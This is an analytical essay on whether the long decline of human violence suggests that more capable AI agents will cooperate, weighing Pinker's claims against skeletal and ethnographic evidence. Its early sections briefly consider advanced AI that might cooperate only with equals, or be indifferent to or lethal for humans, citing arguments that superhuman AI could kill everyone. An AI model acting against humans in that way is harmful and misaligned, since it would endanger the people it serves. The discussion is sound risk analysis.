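# Does the long-run decline of violence tell us whether smarter agents cooperate more?

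## What is the argument from human history to peaceful AI?

In 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that human violence has declined over thousands of years and that the present is probably the most peaceful time in our species' existence. He argued that war, murder, genocide, torture, slavery and the beating of children had all declined. He credited strong states, trade and the spread of reasoning, among other causes, but he did not think the decline had been smooth or was guaranteed to continue.

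The book is about people, but part of Pinker's reasoning applies to any agent that can reason, prefers to stay unharmed and lives among other reasoners who could harm it. He argued that such an agent has grounds to favour a rule against harming. Futurists took an early interest, and We Blog the World reported on Pinker's talk about declining violence at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco meeting on the future of technology. More recently, the economist Scott Sumner has drawn a hopeful lesson for AI from the decline. He even expects an "unaligned" AI, one that does not share its makers' values, to have better ethics than an aligned one, according to Bayesian Investor's *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025).

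Spelled out, the inference from history to AI has four premises:

1. Violence per person has fallen over the long run of human history.
2. Greater intelligence, or organization on a larger scale, caused the fall.
3. The same cause would act on AI systems.
4. The resulting peace would extend to humans.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. A false premise would remove one reason to expect AI systems to be peaceful, but it would not show that they will be violent.

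### What to count

Violence here means the deliberate use of physical force to injure or kill. Killings leave better records than beatings, so most of the figures are for deaths. War is killing between organized groups, and homicide is the killing of individuals outside war. The two are hard to tell apart where there is no state. If five men ambush someone from the next village to avenge a cousin, one anthropologist may count the death as war and another as homicide. Unless the text says otherwise, the violent death rate therefore includes both, measured in killings per 100,000 people per year.

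Two invented societies show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| | Small society | Modern country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Killings in a year | 5 | 5,000 |
| Deaths from all causes in a year | 25 | 800,000 |
| Violent death rate | 500 per 100,000 | 5 per 100,000 |
| Share of deaths from violence | 20% | 0.6% |

The country has a thousand times as many killings as the small society but a hundredth of the rate. Premise 1 is a claim about rates, because the rate describes the risk to a person living there. Archaeologists usually have to use the share of deaths caused by violence instead, because a cemetery doesn't show how many people were alive. Shares can mislead. If clean water halved the small society's other deaths, from 20 a year to 10, the share of deaths from violence would rise from 20 to 33 percent, even though the number of killings stayed the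 same.

In a public talk, *The Decline of Violence*, Pinker (2012) measured violent deaths both as a yearly rate and as a share of all deaths. He put the average rate of war deaths in non-state societies (those without a central government) at 524 per 100,000 people per year, and the rate for the whole world in this century at 0.3, a fall by a factor of about 1,700. He put the share of people who died violently at 15 percent in "primitive societies" and 0.03 percent now, a fall by a factor of 500. The rate fell more than the share partly because modern people also die less often of other causes.

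The second comparison has a bigger problem. Worldwide, about 800 of every 100,000 people die each year, and 0.3 war deaths per 100,000 would be roughly 0.04 percent of those, so the modern share seems to count only war. Homicide kills roughly six more people per 100,000. Including homicides raises the modern share to about 0.8 percent, so the fall from 15 percent is roughly twentyfold. That would still be an enormous change, if the 15 percent is right.

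### Intelligence and cooperation

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), a set of experiments on public attitudes, uses both a broad and a narrow definition of intelligence. The broad one is the ability to reason, learn, understand the world and solve problems. The narrow one is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so a careful poisoner can count as intelligent. People who hope that smarter agents will be kinder usually have the broad definition in mind and include moral understanding in understanding the world. People who fear advanced AI tend to mean the narrow one.

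Cooperation means acting so that all the parties involved do better than if each pursued its own short-term gain. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in a similar way, and studies how agents can jointly improve their welfare. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Allan Dafoe distinguished cooperative skill from niceness and pointed out that criminals can be very good at cooperating. He still suspects that improving everyone's cooperative skill does more good than harm. Cooperation in this sense can also harm people outside the group, as when two firms fix prices and their customers pay more.

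The standard model of why cooperation is hard is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For example, two villages can each keep the peace or raid the other. In each cell below, village A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps the peace | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A raids** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

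If village B keeps the peace, village A gets 5 by raiding and 3 by refraining. If B raids, A gets 1 by raiding back and 0 by sitting still. So A does better by raiding, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore raid and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the peace. Being smarter doesn't help villages that play once and cannot bind themselves to a treaty, because it only lets them see sooner that raiding is the better choice.

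### Three claims that often run together

The villages won't reach 3 and 3 unless something changes, and three quite different changes could get them there. Each matches a claim people make when they say smarter agents are more peaceful.

One claim is that smarter agents fight each other less because they look further ahead, even if their goals stay just as selfish. Suppose two villages meet repeatedly, with a probability *p* after each round that there will be another. Each keeps the peace until the other raids, then raids in every later round. Keeping the peace is worth 3 a round, or 3/(1 − *p*) in total. Raiding is worth 5 now and 1 a round afterwards, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) in total. Peace is worth at least as much as raiding when *p* is at least one half. A village that considers only the current round misses this, because it compares 5 for raiding with 3 for peace.

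Even in the model, foresight does not guarantee peace. Endless mutual raiding is also stable, since neither village gains by stopping alone. The case for peace also depends on the victim hitting back. A raider collects 5 every round from a neighbour too weak to retaliate, so looking further ahead makes raiding more attractive.

A second claim is that smarter agents have better motives. Suppose each village counts the other's payoff as well as its own, multiplied by some weight *w*. Keeping the peace with a peaceful neighbour is now worth 3 + 3*w*, against 5 for raiding, so peace is the better choice when *w* is above two thirds. At that weight a village also refrains when the other raids, even if the two will never meet again and it faces no punishment. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defends this version of the argument in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025). He observes that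 mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also tend to show more warmth, and that humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. He grants that a brilliant mind could in theory have a stupid value system, but thinks that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. The game gives no reason for *w* to rise with intelligence. Support for that has to come from evidence about actual minds, and a comparison of animals that share an evolutionary history is weak evidence about machines that do not.

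The remaining claim is that larger organizations keep the peace. Suppose a king rules both villages and fines any raider 3. Raiding a peaceful neighbour now yields 2 instead of 5, and raiding a hostile one yields −2 instead of 1. Keeping the peace is better in both cases because the payoffs have changed, even though the villagers are as selfish and short-sighted as before. But the fines don't restrain the king himself, and the original table applies again between two kingdoms.

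Foresight, better motives and punishment by kings would each lower the rate of violent death, so a falling rate cannot by itself show which was responsible. The three explanations have very different implications for AI. If violence fell because of foresight, advanced AI systems might live in peace with anyone able to retaliate, but that may not include humans for long. If it fell because people's motives improved, the weak would be safe too, provided that AI systems' motives improve as ours did. If it fell because kings punished violence, peace with an AI system would depend on who has the power to penalize it.

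### How readily people infer good motives

The claim about motives is intuitively appealing, and Myers and Everett measured that appeal in nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. They pre-registered each study, putting their plans on record in advance. In the main studies, British volunteers read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that the character had very high or very low intelligence, and others that a breakthrough had raised the character's intelligence from very low to superhuman. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the character to be. Participants expected more intelligent characters to be more moral, whether human or machine.

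That might only mean that people expect a smart system to know the rules better, which is reasonable. So in later studies Myers and Everett told participants to treat intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals, and they separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining a judgment. Motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair. In one study, with 362 people, the increase in intelligence raised expected competence by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for both the man, Tom, and the machine, OmegaAI. It also raised expected motivation, by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.8 for OmegaAI, even though participants had learned only that the machine had become better at achieving its goals.

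A final study asked 365 people directly what the boost would change. They again expected it to improve motivation, this time by about the same amount for both characters, so it is unclear whether people make this inference more readily about machines than about each other. The same participants expected the smarter AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous, though across the nine studies perceived danger rose in some, fell in others and sometimes did not change.

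These ratings of short vignettes, by mostly British respondents, are evidence about people and have no bearing on whether intelligent machines are moral. They do give us a reason to be wary of our intuitions. If most of us assume, without any evidence, that an agent better at reaching its goals also has better goals, then the fact that the argument from history feels right should count for very little.

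### What would support or undermine each premise

The evidence for Premise 1 is strongest when skeletons, anthropologists' records of small societies, court records of homicide and counts of war dead all agree, because these sources have different weaknesses. The evidence would be weaker if the ancient graves that archaeologists have studied held an unusually high share of violent deaths, or if the earliest foragers were less violent than the farmers who came after them, which would mean that violence rose before it fell. The recent peace could also be too short to distinguish from a lull between great wars.

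If premise 2 is right, schooling or state power should rise before violence falls, and should still predict peace among societies of similar wealth. Other causes could also explain the decline. Better surgery can lower the homicide rate even if people stab each other as often as before, and nuclear weapons may have kept the great powers from fighting without making anyone wiser. Pinker estimates that over the twentieth century Germany lost 144 people per 100,000 per year to war and the United States lost 5.7, though both were educated, industrial, well-organized countries. Even the German figure is well under the 524 he gives for non-state societies. Organization might therefore lower the average death rate while still allowing catastrophes far larger than a village could cause.

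The third premise is that the cause works on minds in general, not only on ours. The best support would be AI systems that cooperate more as they become more capable, without being trained to cooperate. That last condition is hard to meet. Myers and Everett note that more capable models tend to match human moral judgments better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the premise. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they accept that some people grow kinder as they learn and reflect, but call this "a contingent fact about us".

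Pinker's case against fearing AI does not support the premise that smarter agents cooperate more. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling it a fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power, since the two traits "just happened to come bundled in Homo sapiens". If so, gentleness may also accompany intelligence in humans only by chance, and an intelligent machine could lack both gentleness and the will to power.

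Peter McCluskey, writing as Bayesian Investor in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), worries most about premise 4. He gives at least a 90 percent chance that cooperating entities with ethics at least as advanced as ours will dominate the future, but he is much less sure that they will cooperate with humans. Cases in which a strong group treated a weak one well, without fearing it or needing anything from it, would support the premise. Cases in which the strong cooperated with each other at the expense of outsiders would count against it. The death rates behind premise 1 are of limited use here because they count only human deaths and so leave out our treatment of other species, over which we have nearly always had the upper hand.

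## What do ancient skeletons show about violence before states?

For nearly all of our species' roughly 300,000 years, nobody wrote down how people died. Bones are the most direct evidence of killing from that time. They show the share of deaths caused by violence rather than a yearly rate of killing. Violence has fallen much further if that share was 15 percent, as Pinker argued, than if it was 3 percent.

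### How a skeleton shows a killing

Archaeologists look for injuries from around the time of death. Living bone begins to mend within weeks, so a fracture with smooth, rounded edges shows that the victim survived it, while one with sharp edges and no new growth probably dates from the victim's last days. A stone point lodged in a vertebra with no healing around it is among the clearest evidence. Researchers use a microscope to find fainter marks. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, re-examined the cemetery of Jebel Sahaba in Sudan and searched for the flat-bottomed scratches that a stone-tipped projectile leaves when it slides along a bone. Researchers know these marks from experiments on hoofed animals. The team also had to rule out damage by termites and gnawing animals.

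Many killings leave no mark on the skeleton. In *Violence Before Agriculture*, a report written as research for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Thomson and Halstead note that the skeleton makes up only about 60 percent of the target a body presents to an attacker, and that only about a third of the wounds in a study of nineteenth-century arrow injuries damaged bone. Strangling and poison may also leave no mark. Soil, animals and careless digging then destroy some of the wounds that did show on bone. At Ofnet in Germany, archaeologists found 34 skulls arranged together in a cave and count 16 as victims, though all 34 people probably died violently. The recent *Evidence of neolithic cannibalism among farming communities at El Mirador cave* describes a Spanish site where neighbours or outsiders may have killed and eaten a whole family, though nobody has identified a killing wound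 on the bones.

Mass graves, by contrast, can inflate the share of deaths that look violent. Suppose 90 members of a foraging band die of disease and accidents over 30 years, and each is buried alone wherever the band is camping. Raiders then kill the remaining 27. The true share of violent deaths is 27 out of 117, or 23 percent, but an archaeologist who finds only the massacre victims gets 100 percent, and one who finds only a few of the single graves gets zero. Accidents can also inflate the count, because an arrow that misses a deer and hits a hunter makes the same wound as one aimed at him.

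### The 15 percent estimate

Lawrence Keeley, the archaeologist who did most to revive the idea of a violent prehistory, admits in the preface to *War Before Civilization* (1996) that he once helped uncover victims of violence in California, explained the evidence away, and went on believing that the native peoples there had been unusually peaceful. In the book he argues the opposite and graphs nine archaeological cases. Allowing for wounds that leave no trace, he estimated that prehistoric war caused roughly 7 to 40 percent of all deaths. In 2009 Samuel Bowles listed 15 prehistoric areas where war accounted for between 0 and 46 percent of adult deaths. Pinker merged the two lists into one of 21 cases, which averaged 15 percent.

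The anthropologist Brian Ferguson, in *Pinker's List* (2013), checked all 21 and removed seven. Two sites, one in Brittany and one in Denmark, appeared twice under different names, and one Californian entry overlapped with others. Gobero in Niger had no violent deaths. Three more entries rested on a single violent death each, which could have been a homicide rather than war. One of these was Sarai Nahar Rai in India, which Pinker's list puts at 30 percent. Only one of its three supposed victims had a stone blade in the bone. The other two had blades lying against them, but the earth filling their graves came from cooking hearths and was full of such blades.

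Removing these entries does not lower the estimate. By Ferguson's percentages, the 14 remaining entries average about 17 or 18 percent, because most of those he removed were low. Dropping sites with one killing or none makes sense only if the aim is to list wars, since a measure of all violent deaths has to include them.

Ferguson's better objection is that the surviving entries are extreme. In the fourteenth century, attackers at Crow Creek in South Dakota killed at least 486 people from a farming village, about 60 percent of its inhabitants. Pinker's average gives every entry equal weight, so this one massacre accounts for almost 3 of the average's 15 percentage points. Four entries come from the Pacific coast of North America, where remains show more violence than any other long sequence on the continent. Another comes from an Illinois cemetery with unusually high casualties even for a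 violent period. Archaeologists had written about many of these places because they found signs of war there. An average over such places is a rough estimate of how deadly prehistoric war was where it occurred, but it is very weak evidence of how often people in general died by violence.

### The oldest remains

Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli, anthropologists at the Field Museum in Chicago, tried to avoid this problem with a comprehensive survey. They gathered published descriptions of more than 2,900 skeletons from over 400 sites, all more than 10,000 years old. Excluding Jebel Sahaba, they found four skeletons with signs of violence, about one in 700, and interpreted all four as homicides. *New Study of Prehistoric Skeletons*, a Scientific American blog post that supports their view, presents this as strong evidence that war is a recent invention.

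The count of four is probably too low. Ferguson also thinks that war began late, but he lists five people with stone points in or right beside their bones at Vasilyevka III, a Ukrainian cemetery 11,000 to 12,000 years old, and another five probable victims at nearby Voloshkoe. Adding those ten would more than triple the total, so the result depends heavily on which cemeteries and kinds of evidence a surveyor accepts. Very old skeletons are also often incomplete, and if the skull is missing, we can't tell whether the person was hit on the head.

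Comparing injuries only with other injuries is one way around poor preservation. Thomson and Halstead report that Virginia Estabrook did this for Europe and found that 9 percent of injuries from the Middle Paleolithic (roughly 300,000 to 50,000 years ago) had contributed to death. The figure was 19 percent for the Upper Paleolithic, which ended with the ice age 11,700 years ago, and 48 percent for later foragers. Fights may have become deadlier, though these figures don't measure how many fights there were.

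Killing is older than our species. At Sima de los Huesos in Spain, around 430,000 years ago, somebody struck a person twice on the forehead with the same object. *Bioengineering approaches to dynamic impact analysis for cranial fracture interpretation in archaeology* (2026) describes this as the earliest well-documented case of violence between individuals. Another recent paper, *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual*, adds a case from Shanidar Cave in Iraq. Both cases are consistent with the claim by Haas, Piscitelli and Ferguson that groups did not attack other groups until late in prehistory. Nobody has yet found clear evidence of such an attack older than Jebel Sahaba.

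### Jebel Sahaba and Nataruk

Fred Wendorf's team excavated Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery beside the Nile, in the 1960s. The people buried there died at least 13,400 years ago and perhaps more than 18,000. Wendorf reported 59 skeletons, 24 of them with pieces of stone weapons in or among the bones, and the site became the standard example of early war. Some specialists doubted the count because many of the stones were plain flakes that excavators would have treated as waste at any other site. The bone specialist Robert Jurmain accepted only four violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons.

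Crevecoeur and colleagues examined the remains of 61 people and found 106 injuries that earlier researchers had missed. Forty-one people had some kind of lesion, healed or unhealed, and 16 had unhealed wounds from around the time of death. The share of violent deaths in this one cemetery can be almost anything, depending on the rule for counting them:

| What counts as a violent death at Jebel Sahaba | Share of the dead |
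|---|---|
| Jurmain's strict count | 10% |
| Unhealed wounds in the 2021 re-examination | 26% |
| Wendorf's original count | 41% |
| Unhealed wounds, or stone pieces where the flesh had been | 54% |
| The same, plus people buried together with a victim | 64% |

The re-examination also led Crevecoeur and colleagues to conclude that the community suffered repeated raids or ambushes rather than one battle. One man over 30 had three stone chips in a healed wound in his thigh bone and fresh projectile wounds in his shoulder blade and upper arm, so he had survived at least one attack before the one that probably killed him. Ten people had both healed and unhealed wounds, and later burials had disturbed earlier graves. The dead included men, women and children as young as four, and projectiles had struck from behind as often as from in front. The researchers blame severe swings in climate, which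 crowded several groups of fishers and hunters into the few habitable stretches of the valley.

Jebel Sahaba may have been a special cemetery for people who died by violence. If so, we can infer little from it about how violent life was for the wider population. Crevecoeur and colleagues think a special cemetery is less likely, but only 22 percent of skeletons at the nearby cemetery of Wadi Halfa had injuries from violence, healed or not, compared with 62 percent at Jebel Sahaba.

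Nataruk, west of Lake Turkana in Kenya, is 9,500 to 10,500 years old and looks more like a single massacre. The Wall Street Journal's *For Peaceable Humans Don't Look to Prehistory* (2016) reports 27 dead, including six children and a woman late in pregnancy, and says some victims may have had their hands bound. Nobody seems to have buried them. Thomson and Halstead count 10 violent deaths among the 12 skeletons complete enough to examine, while the newspaper gives eight out of ten. Some researchers dispute the signs of violence altogether.

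Those 12 skeletons matter more than such a small sample should, because they are the only ones from sub-Saharan Africa among the nearly 13,000 post-ice-age forager skeletons that Thomson and Halstead analyse. Our species has spent most of its history in that region. Newer finds there help a little. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* (Mole, Sealy and colleagues, 2024) describes a South African burial of at least ten people, including three children killed with a broad, thin blade. But the burial dates from the fifteenth century, which is far too late to make up for the lack of earlier skeletons.

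### What the mammal family tree predicts

In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) estimated how violent a mammal in our position on the family tree would be expected to be. They collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species, covering more than four million deaths. On average, members of the same species caused 0.3 percent of deaths, counting infanticide and cannibalism as well as fights.

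They then tested whether closely related species have similar rates. They used a statistic that is 0 if kinship has no bearing on the rate and 1 if species resemble each other as closely as they would had the rate drifted at random along the branches of the evolutionary tree. The result was about 0.6, so kinship predicts a species' rate only partly. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, are close relatives but differ sharply. Finally, the team left out the human data and predicted our rate from those of our relatives, which gave 2 percent of all deaths. The same method gives 2.3 percent for the ancestor of all primates and 1.8 percent for the ancestor of the apes.

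Primates are among the most intelligent mammals, but they kill their own kind several times as often as the average mammal does. This fits poorly with Goertzel's suggestion that more intelligent species tend to be kinder, though whales, which are also intelligent, rarely kill their own kind. Gómez and colleagues found that killing was more common in species that live in groups and in species that defend territory, but they did not test intelligence.

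The study compared its prediction of 2 percent with records from about 600 human populations, from skeletons to modern death statistics. The share of deaths caused by violence was close to the prediction among prehistoric people. It was higher in most later periods until about 500 years ago, and has since fallen well below the prediction. Prehistoric bands (small nomadic groups) and tribes (villages with little social rank) both matched the prediction. The share was above it in chiefdoms, which have hereditary ranks but no full state, and in the bands and tribes of recent times. In states it was below the prediction.

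The fall at the end is the weakest part. Thomson and Halstead point out that the most recent figures come mainly from yearbooks for 2000, 2001 and 2012 and leave out both world wars. The match at the beginning is also less exact than it looks, because Gómez and colleagues did not correct the prehistoric figures for wounds that leave no mark on bone. They argue that no correction is needed because they found no undercount in periods with both skeletons and statistics, but those periods are recent and their bones are better preserved. Any correction for older bones would raise the prehistoric rate above 2 percent.

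### Before and after farming

Gómez and colleagues assembled data that Pinker has praised for its precision and depth. Thomson and Halstead used the same data to study the narrower question of how violent people were before farming, which meant re-sorting skeletons by way of life. They reclassified 1,559 people of Japan's Jomon culture, whom Gómez and colleagues had grouped with early farmers although they lived mainly by hunting and gathering. They also reclassified 7,342 Californian and Inuit foragers whom the original study had grouped by date.

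Of 13,732 skeletons from before farming, 265 (1.9 percent) show signs of a violent death. Of 12,477 skeletons of early farmers, 646 (5.2 percent) do. Most of these farmers lived without a state, so violence seems to have risen long before governments could have reduced it.

Only 154 of the skeletons are known to be older than 14,000 years, though that period covers about 95 percent of our species' history. Two of the 154 died violently. Even if they were a random sample of the people who lived then, two deaths would be compatible with a true share of violent deaths anywhere from 0.2 to 4.6 percent. New finds come one at a time. *TBH1*, for instance, reports a 12,000-year-old forager from Vietnam found with a projectile point. The ice-age data had included 21 skeletons from that part of the world.

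The sample is also lopsided in space. Just over half of the skeletons from before farming come from Central California, where 1.2 percent died violently. Without them the share before farming would be 2.7 percent instead of 1.9. And the overall comparison is largely one between foragers in the Americas and farmers everywhere else. Separating the two regions, using Thomson and Halstead's counts for the period since the ice age, gives quite different results:

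| | Foragers | Early farmers |
|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 1.5% of 9,315 | 27.8% of 752 |
| Rest of the world | 2.4% of 3,562 | 3.7% of 11,725 |

The share of violent deaths is higher among farmers in both rows, but outside the Americas it is only about one and a half times as high. The much larger increase in the Americas is largely due to three sites in the Southwest, where 123 of 199 people had died violently.

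Early farmers show more violence than foragers even when the farmers' massacres and the most violent forager sites are excluded. Thomson and Halstead list eight probable massacre sites among early farmers, with 268 dead. Four unusually violent sites, including Jebel Sahaba and Nataruk, account for 99 of the 265 victims from before farming. Without these massacre victims and the four violent sites, victims make up about 3.1 percent of farmers and 1.3 percent of foragers. There is also little reason to exclude massacres if farmers really did commit more of them, and Nataruk is the only clear massacre among the forager skeletons.

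Thomson and Halstead think farming raised the death toll mainly by making war more common. Farmers have stores and fields to defend, so they can't walk away from an enemy as easily as nomads can. But the Jomon lived in unusually settled communities for some 9,000 years, and only 0.9 percent of their skeletons show signs of a violent death.

Recent studies in Peru and neighbouring countries show how much violence varied among later peoples. According to *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict*, 38 percent of skulls from the Nazca highlands between 1000 and 1450 CE have fractures, and 13 percent have unhealed ones. People had, on average, eight times as many injuries as in the preceding period. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions* covers 7,983 adults from 116 sites across 10,000 years of Central Andean history, and reports less violence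 when the climate was stable and population pressure was low. If that holds elsewhere, some of the rises and falls in prehistoric violence had nothing to do with how intelligent or well organized people were.

### From shares to yearly rates

To compare these skeletons with modern populations, Thomson and Halstead had to estimate how many killings left no visible mark on the bones. They guessed that 20 percent of killings never marked the skeleton, and that decay had hidden 30 percent of the marks on post-ice-age bones. On those guesses, archaeologists can detect 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of violent deaths. Dividing the observed shares by 0.56 gives 3.4 percent before farming and 9.2 percent among early farmers. The pre-farming figure is close to the 3.7 percent they found for recent foragers in anthropologists' records. The same correction would raise Pinker's 15 percent to more than 25, which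 widens the disagreement.

The second step turns a share of deaths into a yearly rate, which requires knowing how many people died each year of all causes. Nobody knows this for prehistory. Thomson and Halstead borrowed a figure from modern hunter-gatherers, among whom about 3,001 of every 100,000 people die each year. That is 3 percent of the population, and in a population of steady size it implies a life expectancy at birth of about 33 years. The violent death rates are then:

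- before farming: 3,001 × 0.0345 ≈ 103 per 100,000 per year
- early farmers: 3,001 × 0.0925 ≈ 277 per 100,000 per year

The rate before farming is about a fifth of the 524 that Pinker gives for non-state societies, although his figure counts only war. The pre-farming rate is still many times today's world rate.

Thomson and Halstead, who are not archaeologists, say that "a lot of" the correction for missing wounds "is guesswork". They allow that 10 to 30 percent of killings left no mark and that decay hid 10 to 50 percent of the rest, so archaeologists could be detecting between 35 and 81 percent of violent deaths. Life expectancy could also have been 25 or 40 instead of 33. Combining the extremes gives a violent death rate of about 60 to 220 per 100,000 before farming and about 160 to 590 for early farmers.

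The comparison between foragers and farmers is more reliable than either rate, because both calculations use the same correction and the same death rate. If those guesses are wrong by the same amount for both groups, the farmers' rate is still 2.7 times the foragers'. That ratio would be wrong if farmers' bones survived better than foragers', if the two groups died from other causes at different rates, or if Californian foragers were more peaceful than most.

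## What do records of small-scale societies add, and what shape is the long-run trend?

Ethnographers, who live with a community to describe it, can ask who killed a person and why, which skeletons rarely show. They count the killings people remember and divide by the size of the community and the number of years covered. This gives a yearly rate of violent death without correcting for missing bones or guessing how to convert a share of deaths into a rate. But most of these records date from the last two centuries, when nearly every group of foragers already had farmers, traders or officials nearby.

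### Why living foragers are imperfect stand-ins

Foraging communities are tiny, so a rate can rest on very few deaths. The *“Has life gotten better?” supplement* on the blog Cold Takes gives the example of the San Ildefonso Agta in the Philippines, whose rate of 129 per 100,000 comes from eleven killings in 43 years. That implies a population of about 200 and one killing every four years, so a visitor could easily spend a year there, see no violence and conclude that the Agta were peaceful. Even if the count is exact, eleven killings are compatible with an underlying rate from about 65 to 230 per 100,000.

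Thomson and Halstead traced several of the standard figures to their origins and found other problems. Lloyd Warner, who studied the Murngin of northern Australia, counted 100 war deaths over 20 years, then doubled the number because he was sure he had missed some. Without the doubling, the Murngin rate of 330 would be about 165. The figures for the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego come from a time when their population was collapsing from about 3,000 to 400. The count for the Hadza of Tanzania leaves out Hadza killed by neighbouring peoples.

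Contact with states can raise or lower the rate of violent death. In Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013), a collection of published death rates, the !Kung of the Kalahari have 42 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year before firm state authority arrived and 29 afterwards. But outsiders also brought alcohol and guns. Cold Takes notes that all 46 of the deaths Bowles had attributed to war among the Ache of Paraguay were shootings by Paraguayans.

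Recent foragers differ from ancient ones in other ways too. Bows and arrows came late in prehistory, many of the largest game animals are extinct, and farmers have taken much of the best land. Richer land could have supported denser populations with more reason to fight. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe identified ten foraging societies in New Guinea that lived in or beside wetlands, at more than six times the population density of typical nomads. They seem to have been much more violent than most nomads.

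### How the choice of societies drives the average

Our World in Data's collection, which is no longer updated, covers 28 non-state societies. Their violent death rates range from 20 per 100,000 in the Andaman Islands to 1,450 among the Kato of California in the 1840s. Eleven of the societies are in New Guinea, and two of their rates, 1,000 and 480, come from the same book about the Dani. The Kato rate goes back to an article called "A Kato War", so it may describe an unusually bad decade.

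Rutar (2024), in *Establishing an inverted U-shaped pattern of violence and war*, averaged these rates and got 488. He then added ten foraging societies from another list, three of them very peaceful, which lowered the average to 413. The rates for two of the additions, the Ache and the Hiwi, were inflated because they included infanticides and suicides. Correcting them lowered the average to 378. The average for nomadic foragers alone was about 122.

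The gap already appears in the original collection. Its five nomadic forager societies (the Murngin, Tiwi, Inuit, !Kung and Andamanese) have an average rate of about 130, compared with about 570 for the other 23.

Thomson and Halstead made their own selection from a list by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who had left out mounted hunters, fur traders, settled foragers and people who got their grain from farmers. Only eight of his 49 societies had usable death rates. Their median was 124, with a range of 6.6 to 330. The median for small-scale farmers was 595. Rutar's 122 and this 124 rest on much the same handful of societies, so their closeness is not independent confirmation of either figure.

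Either 378 or 488 is a reasonable figure for comparing life with and without a state. For life before farming, a figure near 122 is much more relevant, and Pinker's 524 for non-state societies is far too high.

### Who killed whom in foraging bands

Rates of violent death don't show whether people died in wars or in quarrels. Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, tried to find out. To avoid choosing the societies themselves, they took a standard anthropological sample of cultures and used other researchers' ratings to pick out the 21 that lived in mobile foraging bands. For each society, they read the earliest good ethnography and recorded every killing it described, which gave 148 lethal events, some with several victims.

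Three of the 21 societies had no killings at all, and the median was four. The Tiwi, who live on islands off northern Australia, had 69. In the 135 events with clear information about killers and victims, 55 percent had one killer and one victim. Several people killed a single victim in 23 percent, and several people killed more than one victim in 22 percent. In ten of the 21 societies, no event involved more than one killer. The Tiwi differ so much from the rest that Fry and Söderberg also gave the reasons for killing separately:

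| Reason for the killing | Tiwi (69 events) | Other 20 societies (79) | All 21 (148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dispute | 35% | 63% | 50% |
| Dispute between groups | 55% | 15% | 34% |
| Other (family feuds, executions, accidents, starvation) | 10% | 22% | 16% |

The personal disputes were often about a particular woman or about revenge for an earlier killing. Only two of the 148 events were fights over borders or resources. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most killings in foraging bands were homicides, a few were part of feuds, and a minority were acts of war.

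The study counts 148 events, which can't be converted into a death rate without the size of each population and the number of years covered. Counting events also understates raids' share of the deaths. If eight quarrels kill one person each and two raids kill six each, raids make up 20 percent of the events and 60 percent of the deaths.

Samuel Bowles, whose work on ancient war Fry and Söderberg had criticized, argued in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013) that their sample understates ancient war for four reasons. It leaves out settled foragers, who fought a great deal. It also omits archaeological evidence. All 21 societies lived at least formally under states that were trying to suppress fighting. Finally, the climate has been stable for the last two centuries, whereas the climate swings of the ice age would have forced strangers to compete for land. Bowles also noted that Fry and Söderberg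 list two killings in the Andaman Islands, both within a tribe, although a book they cite describes raids in which one Andaman tribe killed four members of others.

Bowles's own figures make the Tiwi look less exceptional. He estimated the share of all deaths due to conflict between groups in eight recent societies, and only two had a lower share than the Tiwi. His estimates also contain errors, including in the count of Ache deaths, but he calculated that removing the two doubtful societies would lower the average only from 14 to 11 percent.

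Much of the disagreement is about the word "war". Bowles counts any killing in which members of one group cooperate against a member of another, whatever their motive, while Fry and Söderberg treat revenge on a particular killer as personal. Moving all 17 revenge killings and the six family feuds into the row for disputes between groups would raise its share from 34 to 49 percent. That is an upper limit, since some avengers may have acted alone or against someone in their own band. Definitions also explain why Fry earlier found no war in 20 of 28 nomadic societies, while Boehm found conflict between bands in 59 percent of the societies he studied. Much of the conflict Boehm counted consisted of single acts of revenge.

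Pinker made the same complaint in a reply to the journalist John Horgan, published on the blog Why Evolution Is True as *Steve Pinker demolishes John Horgan’s view of war* (2016). He argued that scholars can make prehistoric war disappear only by refusing to count feuds, raids and one-on-one killings. When several relatives avenge a murder and the other side retaliates, he argued, whether that counts as a war depends on the definition. He credited the military historian Azar Gat with showing how critics had gradually retreated from denying that people without states killed each other to denying that they did so very often.

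Pinker is right that calling a killing homicide or war doesn't matter for premise 1, because the violent death rate counts both. But this also limits his reply, because a broader definition of war only reclassifies some homicides as war deaths and leaves the rate for nomads near 122.

### Aboriginal Australia

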